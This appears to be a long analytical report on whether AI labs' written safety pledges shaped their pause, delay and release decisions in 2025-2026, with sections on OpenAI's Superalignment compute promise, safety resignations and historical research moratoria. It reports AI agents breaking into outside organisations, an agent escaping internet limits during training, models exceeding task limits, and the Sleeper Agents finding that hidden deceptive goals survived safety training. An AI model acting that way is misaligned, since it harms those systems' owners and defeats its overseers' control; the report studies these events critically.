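The test can also be unfair to an honest company, because developers learn most about a threshold when they get close to it. A notice period would help. If a company could tighten its framework immediately but had to wait six months for any loosening to take effect, it could still correct mistakes but couldn't weaken a rule to release a model the following week.

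## Decisions to train, pause and release

Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI, which could rewrite their safety frameworks whenever they liked, have several times stopped training, held back a model or added safeguards that cost them money. For each decision, we can ask whether an earlier written promise called for it, whether the company cited that promise, and whether an incident, a law or a commercial reason would have been enough to explain it.

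The last question matters most, because a promise changes nothing if the company would have acted the same way without it. The company's own explanation is weak evidence, since it would rather say it followed its policy than say it panicked. If it had a policy that applied and didn't mention it, that would be somewhat better evidence that the policy wasn't the reason.

### Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

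In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. It was the first Anthropic model to trigger them, after evaluators found that it might help novices make biological weapons, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company's modelling suggested it might be possible to make "something like COVID or a more dangerous version of the flu". Anthropic's policy required it to act because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, even though it had not shown that the model had done so.

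This is probably the clearest case of a written promise affecting a release. The policy called for the safeguards, Anthropic cited it, and neither a public incident nor a US law forced the company to add them. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to block recipes for viruses, since an attack traced to Claude could ruin the company. But those reasons don't explain why it tightened the protection of its model weights at the same time. It had written down both requirements before it knew what Opus 4 could do.

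Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete found that when Anthropic released Opus 4, its policy contained general capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed "warning sign evaluations" it had promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy, but the main version history didn't mention it explicitly.

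The missing tests mattered because Anthropic also announced that it had ruled out any need for ASL-4 safeguards on Opus 4. Outsiders could have assessed that claim more easily if Anthropic had published the warning signs beforehand. Anthropic kept the part of its promise that applied to Opus 4, but it had already dropped a part that would have prepared it for more dangerous models.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 without a safety report, which led to a dispute over timing. At the White House in 2023, Google had promised to publish reports on significant new models, including the results of safety tests. Google said the March version was "experimental" and that a model card, a short document about a model's abilities and testing, would come later. It published a brief card in April and a fuller one later that month.

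In August 2025, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google told TIME that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous safety checks, some by outside testers.

Google's reply is hard to refute because neither promise gave a deadline for the report. But the "experimental" label is a poor excuse for the delay, since people can misuse a model whether or not its maker considers it finished. Competition gave Google enough reason to release early. Critics could quote the commitments, but the commitments didn't prevent the delay.

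### The incidents of 2026

The decisions of 2026 are harder to interpret because many followed alarming failures. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Meta reported a similar case in August, and Google three in September. Google's cases dated from May, and it disclosed them after The Wall Street Journal inquired.

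These incidents occurred during testing, and Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* noted that they had caused no significant consequences so far. But they showed that models would act outside their developers' own computers in ways the developers had forbidden. Even a company that had never signed a pledge would have had reasons to react, including legal liability and the trust of its customers.

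### OpenAI's Astra models

OpenAI had made a written promise that applied to the first of its decisions. Under the 2025 version of its safety framework, a model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI is also supposed to halt development until it has specified the standard those safeguards must meet.

OpenAI warned on 7 August 2026 that GPT-6 Astra might be at that level for hacking. It then stopped internal work on Astra that didn't meet its tightened controls. It also put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August.

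OpenAI did roughly what its framework called for, and it cited both the Critical finding and the attack on Hugging Face in explaining the pause. After that attack, it could hardly have continued as before, whatever it had written in 2025. The framework may have affected how much work it stopped, because the Critical finding concerned Astra's capabilities and would have applied even if no model had escaped.

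It is less clear that OpenAI met its own condition for resuming. Without a revised framework, outsiders have no settled standard for checking the safeguards on a Critical model.

OpenAI formally placed Astra at the Critical level on 1 September and began releasing it to selected organisations two days later, 27 days after its first warning. The version for general customers refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full hacking abilities. OpenAI's framework and the Seoul commitments both allowed it to release a dangerous model, even one at the Critical level, if it judged its safeguards good enough.

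The framework probably shaped this restricted release, though OpenAI might have done something similar without it. In April, Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The two companies had different frameworks but responded to the same danger in similar ways. Both would want to avoid the damage to their reputations if criminals used their models to attack a bank.

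OpenAI's second pause, in September, had less to do with any written promise. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around the limits on its internet access. Within days, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models until it was confident it had additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier cases in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

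In both accounts, an incident came first. The thresholds in OpenAI's framework depend mostly on what a model can do, and they include no obvious rule about when to stop training a model that has disobeyed. OpenAI could have paused in September without a framework.

News emerged on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. KTVU reported that the company's own researchers had raised safety concerns, and that OpenAI said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its tasks.

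No known promise specifically required OpenAI to shelve a model for that reason. It also had a commercial reason to do so, because businesses won't pay for an agent that does things they haven't authorised. The next day, Sam Altman signed the White House Accord, which has a clause about controls to stop models from hacking other systems, so releasing GPT-6.1 Astra a few weeks later would have been awkward. But OpenAI made its decision before he signed, so the accord can't be an earlier promise that prompted it.

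The researchers' role is more encouraging for defenders of pledges. Staff who object to a release are in a stronger position if they can point to a standard their employer has publicly accepted. OpenAI's researchers may have done this, but the reports don't describe their arguments.

### Anthropic's pause of riskier training

At the end of August, Anthropic announced that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, simulated settings where a model learns by attempting tasks. It also suspended some cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* described both steps as a response to the incidents in which Anthropic's models had reached real computer systems.

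Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that product teams temporarily stopped developing new features and that engineers who moved to security work had to meet set criteria before returning to their old roles. These criteria gave Anthropic a standard for ending part of the interruption, but it chose them after the incidents. The August pause fits well with Anthropic's earlier statement that it would "strongly consider pausing", but that statement did not require it to pause.

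In the same announcement explaining the pause, Anthropic mentioned that many of its employees and some of its leaders had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling for more coordination on pacing, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic brought up the letter in connection with what it might do next, and the letter did not oblige it to stop any training.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, called the pauses a good first step. He told Fortune that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He did not claim the pauses as a success for the July letter, although he had reason to because Guidelight had helped organise it.

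### The releases of November

On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organisations. Freedom Bunker described them as the company's most powerful models yet. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November, according to Zvi on the thezvi blog. This was about seven weeks after the news that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1, so OpenAI's customers probably waited only a few weeks longer than planned for a new Astra model.

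Dianne Penn, who runs product management for research at Anthropic, defended its releases by telling CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing." Her answer matches Amodei's September essay, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* summarised it. But Anthropic never named a rate of progress that would be too fast, so it could describe almost any release schedule as pacing.

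Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations, which limits who can misuse it. The restriction does much less to prevent a loss of control, because a model can act against its developer's instructions even when the customer using it is trustworthy.

The extra safety reviews that OpenAI described that month give it more chances to catch a problem. OpenAI also published a system card, a detailed safety report, for GPT-6.2. To judge whether OpenAI was right to release GPT-6.2 after shelving GPT-6.1, outsiders would need to know how often each model exceeded its authority in the same tests and what rate OpenAI considers acceptable.

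Neither company had promised to hold back its next model until outsiders were satisfied, so the November releases did not break a pledge. But they suggest that the August and September pauses were temporary and that neither company had changed its general direction. Axios had already written at the beginning of September that "neither is stopping".

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, in the second part of his essay on pacing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if the company still wasn't satisfied with its safety and security. He wrote that the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents", as quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

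Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reported that Anthropic had raised its standards for training the next generation of models. The company wanted time to protect the weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. It was also building restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Before using a major algorithmic change in training, it would assess whether it could still monitor the resulting model. A delay at this stage is useful because a company can't lose control of a model it hasn't trained.

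Anthropic did more than it had promised when it delayed its own training. Amodei's September essay had not committed the company to slowing down alone, and the prospectus for its share sale, published on 26 October, even suggested that it wouldn't. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators but that other forms of pacing had to apply to the whole industry.

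The September essay could still have been part of the reason. Amodei had told every other company that the frontier was moving too fast, and he would have looked foolish if Anthropic had then begun its next big training run on schedule with security he considered inadequate. He presented the company's steps as showing that it believed in the principles he was proposing. In a sense he was citing his own argument, though it was not a rule that bound the company.

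Anthropic had commercial reasons too. It had already disclosed in the prospectus that it was delaying the training of a new model by more than a month to protect its weights and intellectual property from theft. A company would want to protect its most valuable asset even if it dismissed existential risk. The work on alignment is harder to explain by commercial motives, although customers also prefer models that follow instructions.

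Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. Anthropic also decides when its own work is good enough. On social media, one critic accused the company of missing its schedule and calling the delay restraint. Tech Trenches does believe that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk is a reasonable basis for believing the delay happened, but much weaker evidence of the motive.

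Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, losing the full six weeks would cut its lead by nearly half. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR had estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, Anthropic would make as much progress in six weeks as it had previously made in about twelve.

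The actual loss is probably smaller, because Anthropic delayed only the pretraining of one model. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that smaller research projects continued. The company could also keep selling and improving its existing models. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Index funds, which had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons, may have caused some of the rise, but investors clearly didn't regard the delay as a disaster.

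### The hold on releases and the 14-day wait

Reports of the essay differ on how much Anthropic is withholding from customers. The Business Times wrote that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, which could still allow restricted releases like that of Mythos 5.2. Business Today wrote that Anthropic was holding back some frontier models until it gets better at detecting and preventing misuse. This narrower account is easier to reconcile with the release of Fable 5.2 three weeks earlier, though the pause could have begun after that release.

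A company that holds back a release can still use the model internally. Internal use may matter more than release for existential safety, because a model that customers never see can still help to design a stronger successor. Two of the other steps in the essay address this. Anthropic delayed full internal use of one frontier model, and it promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research that would make future models more capable. Alignment and security work can begin as soon as Anthropic approves the model for internal use.

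The wait is meant to give people time to study a model before it speeds up the next round of development. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days apart. If Anthropic finishes training important models at about that rate, a 14-day wait would cover more than a quarter of the time between them. Fourteen days is enough to notice some problems, but the wait would delay Anthropic's research by less than this fraction suggests, since its staff could keep working with the previous model.

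Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks even this would be too short to stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams (2026). Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as capability research and which as safety research, and that nobody outside the company has promised to check which jobs use the new model. A project to make a model better at finding software bugs, for example, could plausibly count as either.

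Still, the 14-day wait is hard to explain by profit alone. The core of Anthropic's business plan, as Zvi reads the prospectus, is using AI to build better AI, and the company has now promised to interrupt that process briefly after every major model. It may gain good publicity or more influence over the law it is proposing, but those benefits are indirect.

Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. thezvi says Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks he would notice if this became true, and then act on it. On the same day, OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other laboratories to commit to the same. Tech Trenches noted that OpenAI set no numerical threshold. Each company has promised to stop under conditions that only it can recognise.

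The delays would mean more if outsiders could measure them. According to Zvi, OpenAI has suggested using the perplexity of its base models, which is roughly how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. Lower perplexity generally means a more capable model. If companies published comparable figures, outsiders could see whether progress had slowed, though they would still have to trust each company to include every model it had trained.

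### Written standards or incidents?

Defenders of pledges can argue that written standards gave staff and leaders something to act on. An employee who says only that a model worries them can easily lose an argument about a launch date, but if they can show that the model may have crossed a published threshold, the people who want to proceed have to justify doing so. Claude Opus 4 is good evidence for this view, and the Critical label on Astra is decent evidence. In both cases, the company had defined a danger in advance and then applied the definition to a product it wanted to sell.

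The argument that incidents change companies' behaviour rests mainly on timing. The 2023 pause letter "changed nothing", according to Lawfare, because no laboratory could be confident that the others would pause too. By the summer of 2026, companies had much better evidence that their models could get out of control, and OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training within about six weeks of the Hugging Face disclosure. They still faced competitive pressure and had no agreement to stop together.

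"Pacing the Frontier" came out in the same summer, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, although the writer Jasmine Sun recalled the opposite order in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*. Employees had been circulating the letter privately, so the attack may not have prompted them to write it. But the industry was already alarmed when they published it, so the letter may not deserve a share of the credit. Sun also described how concern about safety later merged with public anger about data centres, which put pressure on politicians that had little to do with any pledge.

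Incidents don't explain every decision to hold back a model. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, before the public knew about any of these break-ins. It had also held back the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022, a year before it published its scaling policy. Amodei wanted to avoid starting a race, and the decision probably cost the company billions of dollars, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*. This suggests that some of Anthropic's restraint comes from its leaders' beliefs, and that they would probably have acted cautiously in some cases even without a written policy.

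Google's response also counts against the view that incidents alone explain why a company pauses training. Its models had also broken into other companies, yet Freedom Bunker reported that it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. It does not appear to have announced a pause in training comparable to OpenAI's. Google's incidents were less serious than OpenAI's, so the comparison is imperfect. But a company evidently can carry on after an incident, so leadership, staff pressure and perhaps earlier promises may also affect what it does.

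On balance, incidents and the scrutiny that followed explain most of what OpenAI and Anthropic did in August and September 2026. Written thresholds affected how Anthropic handled Claude Opus 4, and probably how OpenAI handled Astra. The November delay is harder to explain, because no promise required it and Anthropic says no incident prompted it. January will be a better test, because if Anthropic still considers its security inadequate and a rival has just released a stronger model, extending the delay would be expensive and therefore stronger evidence of commitment than the first six weeks.

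| Decision | Did an earlier promise call for it? | Did the company cite it? | Would something else have been enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, March 2025: releases Gemini 2.5 Pro before its safety report | No, it had promised a report, though without a date | Only to defend itself later | Yes, competition |
| Anthropic, May 2025: stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 | Yes | Yes | Probably not for all of them |
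| OpenAI, August 2026: pauses some training | Yes, if Astra was at the Critical level | Partly, alongside the Hugging Face attack | Yes, the attack |
| Anthropic, August 2026: pauses higher-risk training environments | It had promised only to consider pausing | No clear sign; it mentioned the July letter | Yes, its own incidents |
| OpenAI, September 2026: restricts the release of GPT-6 Astra | Yes, for safeguards in general | Yes, through the Critical label | Possibly, fear of liability |
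| OpenAI, September 2026: pauses training again | No specific promise | No clear sign | Yes, further incidents |
| OpenAI, September 2026: shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | No specific promise | No clear sign | Probably, since customers want obedient agents |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, November 2026: release GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 | No | Anthropic said it had never called for a pause | Yes, competition and revenue |
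| Anthropic, November 2026: delays pretraining by at least six weeks | No | It cited its call for pacing | Possibly, protection against theft |
| Anthropic, November 2026: 14-day wait before a new model assists research on its successors | No | It cited its call for pacing | Hard to tell, since the benefits are indirect |

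## Research priorities, staffing and resignations after signing

A company can pause a training run for six weeks and then carry on as before. If signing a pledge changes signatories' priorities, it should also affect decisions that are harder to reverse, such as what they build, how they allocate computing power and staff, and whether they stay in their jobs.

### Warning about AI while building it

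Elon Musk's record looks the most contradictory. He registered xAI in Nevada in March 2023, about two weeks before the Future of Life Institute published the pause letter with his signature. He announced the company in July, before the six-month pause requested in the letter would have ended, and released its first chatbot, Grok, in November.

When Musk launched xAI, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause didn't seem realistic, so he would try to build a good version himself. He later said he had known the letter would be futile but had wanted to be on record as recommending a pause. In September 2026 he was still saying that he had been "sounding the alarm on AI for a long time", according to LBC. He can consistently support a general pause and still build AI without one, just as someone can vote for higher taxes and decline to send the government extra money when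 the vote fails.

Musk may have kept to the pause he asked of others, because the letter covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4 and the first Grok scored below GPT-4 in xAI's own tests. It is fairer to criticise him for making a later pause harder to arrange, since xAI added to the competitive pressure that the letter's organisers wanted to reduce.

The three laboratory heads who signed the extinction statement in May 2023 had not asked anyone to stop building AI. Eight days earlier, Sam Altman and two OpenAI colleagues had written that trying to prevent superintelligence would be risky and difficult, because building it gets cheaper every year and stopping everyone might take something like global surveillance. Demis Hassabis has mostly defended his work by pointing to its benefits to science, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won him a share of a Nobel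 Prize.

Amodei has given the fullest defence. He argues that the chance of disaster from AI depends on how developers train models, inspect them and hold them back, so a careful company can lower it for everyone. He considers stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Anthropic also argues that safety researchers need strong models to study. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described a planned experiment in which Evan Hubinger would give a version of Claude a public goal and a secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He would then test whether standard training removed the deception. His colleague Jared Kaplan warned him that the deception might disappear because deceiving people is inefficient. *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January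 2024, reported related experiments in which the hidden behaviour survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models.

That result is good evidence that some safety research requires large models. It is a much weaker reason to keep building stronger models or to sell them, because Hubinger's team studied models that Anthropic already had.

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that careful work can make the risks very small. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. The answer would be useful because Amodei has given two different kinds of reason for building. If he is worried mainly about being overtaken, he should welcome a universal pause. If he thinks that the benefits justify building anyway, he should oppose it, and a better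 system of pledges between companies wouldn't change his mind.

The extinction statement contains no promise, so none of the three executives has breached it by building frontier models. A better test of priorities is how much of its resources a company devotes to preventing the danger. OpenAI gave a figure for this five weeks after the statement.

### One fifth of OpenAI's computing power

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and another signatory of the extinction statement, would lead it with the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI warned that superintelligence could lead to human extinction and aimed to solve the technical problem within four years. It said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to this work.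 (*Compute* means computing power, which AI researchers need for most large experiments.)

The words "secured to date" make the promise smaller than it sounds. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing by July 2023, then bought more and used 1,000 units over the next four years. It could keep its promise with 20 units, or 2% of what it used. Someone who remembered the promise as "20% of OpenAI's computing power" would expect 200 units.

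The promise also had no yearly minimum, so OpenAI could in theory provide most of the computing near the end, in 2027. It didn't reserve all the computing for the new team, either. OpenAI expected "many teams to contribute", so work elsewhere in the company could count.

In May 2024, less than eleven months into the four years, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received the resources it was promised, citing people familiar with its work. According to Quartz, those sources said that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for the specialised chips used to train AI, and that the team's computing budget had never come close to 20%. In a report reposted by OODA Loop, a member of the team said that it often couldn't get even a fraction of the promised compute, and that this was one of the reasons several members resigned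 that week.

These sources were anonymous, and some may have been the same people, but Leike made the central complaint under his own name. In his public posts, as summarised in Palazzolo's *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name*, Leike said that Altman and the other leaders had failed to give the team enough resources or enough say over the company's work.

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in mid-May. Goldman (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that the company had dissolved their team and would fold its work into broader research. When he left, Leike told OpenAI's remaining employees that he was counting on them to change the company's culture.

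Altman thanked Leike and accepted that the company had more to do. That summer, after US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the promise, he wrote that it was committed to allocating at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company.

| Version of the promise | What counts as keeping it | Amount due in the example above |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023, read literally | Work on aligning superintelligence, by any team | 20 units |
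| July 2023, as many people remembered it | Work by the Superalignment team | 200 units |
| Altman, summer 2024 | Any safety work in the company | 200 units, if it covers all computing over the same period |

Altman's version promises more computing but defines the work much more loosely. Training a chatbot to refuse requests for bomb recipes is safety work, and perhaps filtering abusive images is too. OpenAI could spend a fifth of its computing on such things without learning how to control a superintelligence.

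OpenAI probably broke the promise as its own team understood it. It is harder to say whether it broke the literal promise, because the four years don't end until July 2027 and OpenAI doesn't publish the accounts outsiders would need to check. The pledge may still have had some effect. It helped OpenAI recruit for a team that, before it closed, published research on whether weak models could supervise stronger ones. The public number also gave Leike's team a claim on resources, though evidently not a very strong one. The claim would have been stronger if OpenAI had promised a fixed number of chips each quarter and published how many the team received.

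The departures continued after the team closed. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported in August that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of human-level AI had left. This happened within fifteen months of OpenAI's leaders calling extinction risk a global priority. The departures weren't all a loss to the field, because Leike went to Anthropic to continue the same research.

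### Moving engineers to safety work

In August 2026, Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers to security and safety work after its models had broken into other organisations' systems. At the end of November, it announced further moves. Mathur reported that dozens of technical employees had already switched to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders, were about to follow. Most of those who had already switched came from the teams that train Claude and run it for customers.

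Andrew Trask counted 5,567 Anthropic employees on LinkedIn in July. By that count, the August group was about 2.7% of the workforce, and 100 more people would be another 1.8%. We can't simply add the groups, because the August reassignments were temporary and some people may have moved twice. The moves are still substantial, especially since a senior pretraining researcher who spends six months on alignment isn't making the next model more powerful during that time.

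The incidents easily explain the August moves. The November ones look more like a deliberate change of priorities, because they accompanied a training delay that Amodei said no incident had prompted. But "safety" here covers several kinds of work, including security. Anthropic said it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and was replacing outside software with its own. Better security also protects trade secrets, and it does little about a model whose goals are wrong.

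We also can't tell from transfers how Anthropic's overall balance of work has changed. If it moves 100 people from model training to safety and hires 100 replacements, safety work grows but capability work doesn't shrink. Staff numbers also matter less as AI does more of the research. Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms thezvi reproduced, pointed to Anthropic's $500 billion in computing deals and its heavy internal use of computing to speed up AI research. Amodei disputed parts of Calvin's list. Outsiders would learn more about Anthropic's priorities from how it divides its computing than from further staff announcements.

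No leading laboratory appears to regularly publish the share of its staff or computing devoted to safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University estimated that about 2% of AI papers published from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety, broadly defined. That period ended just before the pause letter and the extinction statement, so the estimate is useful mainly as a baseline. Around 70% of the AI researchers whom Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed in late 2023 wanted safety research to have a higher priority, but this may not have affected what they worked on.

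There is no good evidence that any pledge raised safety's share of AI work. That share may well have risen since 2023, but researchers would still have to separate the effect of the pledges from that of ChatGPT, which drew money and students into every part of the field from late 2022.

### What Coxon gave up

Jacob Coxon signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 and announced six weeks later that he was leaving Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining there and at OpenAI for about three years. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and gambling with people's lives.

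Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and employees had to stay for six before they received any shares, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Investors valued the company at $1.5 trillion when it went public in November. Axios noted that earlier researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked for years and presumably received their stock before leaving. Because Coxon gave up his shares, it is harder to dismiss his warning as advertising for Anthropic.

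He kept his OpenAI shares, so it was not a complete sacrifice. When the Stanford professor Robert Reich asked him about them on 9 November, he agreed that they were "blood money" and said, "I like money, bro." NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that he also said he would donate the money if he thought it would change anything. A few days later, after people mocked him online, he promised to give the full value of his shares to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

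This new pledge is a commitment that could cost Coxon a lot of money. It is also very hard to check, because he hasn't disclosed how many shares he has or named the organisations, and he may not be able to sell easily until OpenAI goes public, possibly in 2027. He made the promise after public ridicule, so he was probably acting partly to protect his reputation. Public pressure is supposed to work this way, and it may also help make him keep his word.

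His resignation drew far more attention than most open letters, and his post had over 115 million views within two days. Two current Anthropic employees publicly confirmed some of his claims, as Fortune (2026) reported, and one of them, Hubinger, added that the company didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, credits the resignation with bringing safety concerns into the mainstream.

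It is less clear what the companies did differently. Amodei published his first essay on pacing four days later. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observed that Amodei repeated Coxon's diagnosis almost point by point without naming him. But Amodei gave other reasons for writing the essay, so Coxon may have had more influence on its timing than on Amodei's views.

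OpenAI's share sale presents a similar difficulty. Altman told Fortune that going public in 2026 would be inadvisable, mainly because of growing concern about safety. Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026) raised the possibility that OpenAI had already planned the delay and that Coxon had only prompted the announcement. Anthropic went ahead with its own sale.

Coxon isn't sure he was right to leave. He told Reich that he might have had more impact by staying and doing safety research, and that he might go back. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but was worried about what competition would make it do later. Since then he has called on Anthropic to refuse to build AI that designs its own successors. He now thinks only political action will slow the companies down.

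Whether a resignation reduces the danger depends partly on who resigns. A company that loses a pretraining researcher is less able to build stronger models, at least until it finds a replacement, while one that loses safety researchers loses people who might have caught a problem. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, had left earlier, planning to study poetry. His letter on leaving warned that "the world is in peril", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost*.

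Resigning can work better when there is a specific demand that the company can easily meet. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. The next month, after Vox reported on these agreements, OpenAI released former employees from them and said it would not take back anyone's vested shares. OpenAI could make that change without slowing any research, whereas Coxon wants the company to give up its central plan.

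### The biologists' moratorium of 1974

Scientists have sometimes promised to stop their own research. In July 1974, eleven American researchers led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter about recombinant DNA, a new technique for joining genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people.

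They promised to put off two kinds of experiment and asked scientists around the world to join them:

- giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, where those bacteria didn't already have such traits
- joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria

The paper advised caution about inserting other animal DNA into bacteria but didn't ask anyone to stop. The delay was to last until scientists had better assessed the hazards or found ways to contain them.

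No violation came to light in the seven months that followed. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, the California conference centre where AI researchers would draft their own principles in 2017. They replaced the moratorium with graded precautions. Riskier experiments would require more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them, and the most dangerous ones would remain off limits. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into rules for the research it funded.

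Research flourished after the moratorium, which had delayed biology very little. Bacteria were producing human insulin by 1978, and patients could buy it from 1982. The NIH relaxed its rules as experience accumulated without any known disaster.

This is much better evidence for the power of a pledge than anything in the AI record so far. Ambitious researchers were able to do the experiments and wanted to, and neither an accident nor a law had forced them to stop. But the signatories had the support of the NIH, which controlled much of the funding. Stanley Cohen, one of the eleven, also supplied other laboratories with a ring of bacterial DNA that was useful for the technique, and asked recipients to promise not to use it for the riskier combinations.

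Researchers complied less reliably once there was a valuable prize. In 1977, a San Francisco team racing to copy the rat insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA before the NIH had certified it. They later destroyed the copies they had made. By then the restrictions were formal rules rather than a voluntary moratorium, so competition can lead researchers to break either.

### The physicists who refused "Star Wars" money

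In 1983, President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme to develop a shield against nuclear missiles. Critics called it "Star Wars". Two years later, physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois circulated a pledge not to seek or accept its funding. They thought a reliable shield was technically unrealistic and that trying to build one would speed up the arms race.

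By 1986, about 6,500 academic scientists and graduate students had signed a pledge to refuse funding from the US Strategic Defense Initiative, including more than half of the faculty in the country's twenty leading physics departments. There is no well-known case of a signatory taking the money, though nobody seems to have checked systematically. Many gave up little, because their research on galaxies or subatomic particles wasn't relevant to the programme. A laser specialist, or a student looking for a first grant, might have given up much more.

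The programme went on without them, with thousands of research proposals from other scientists, and most of its money went to defence companies and government weapons laboratories anyway. Congress repeatedly gave Reagan less than he asked for, and the scientists' refusal to take part probably helped the programme's opponents in those debates. But the opponents also had technical arguments, including those in a sceptical 1987 American Physical Society report on laser and particle-beam weapons. The programme lasted until 1993, when the Clinton administration renamed it and gave it more modest aims.

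### Which conditions apply to AI?

Both groups of scientists seem to have kept their promises, but only the biologists stopped the work they were worried about. Whether each group stopped depended largely on who else could do the work and who could put pressure on the scientists.

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Missile defence, mid-1980s | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who did most of the work? | Academic laboratories, which joined the moratorium | Companies and weapons laboratories, which did not refuse | A handful of companies |
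| How easy was it to recognise a breach? | Fairly easy, with two defined kinds of experiment | Fairly easy, since researchers had to accept money from one programme | Hard, because safety and capability research overlap |
| What did people lose by abstaining? | A few months of research | Grants | Possibly a lead worth billions of dollars |
| Who could put pressure on others? | The main funder and close colleagues | Nobody with control over the programme's other staff | Governments and chip suppliers, if they chose to |
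| When would it end? | After a better assessment of the risks, with a conference planned | No date | No agreed end point |
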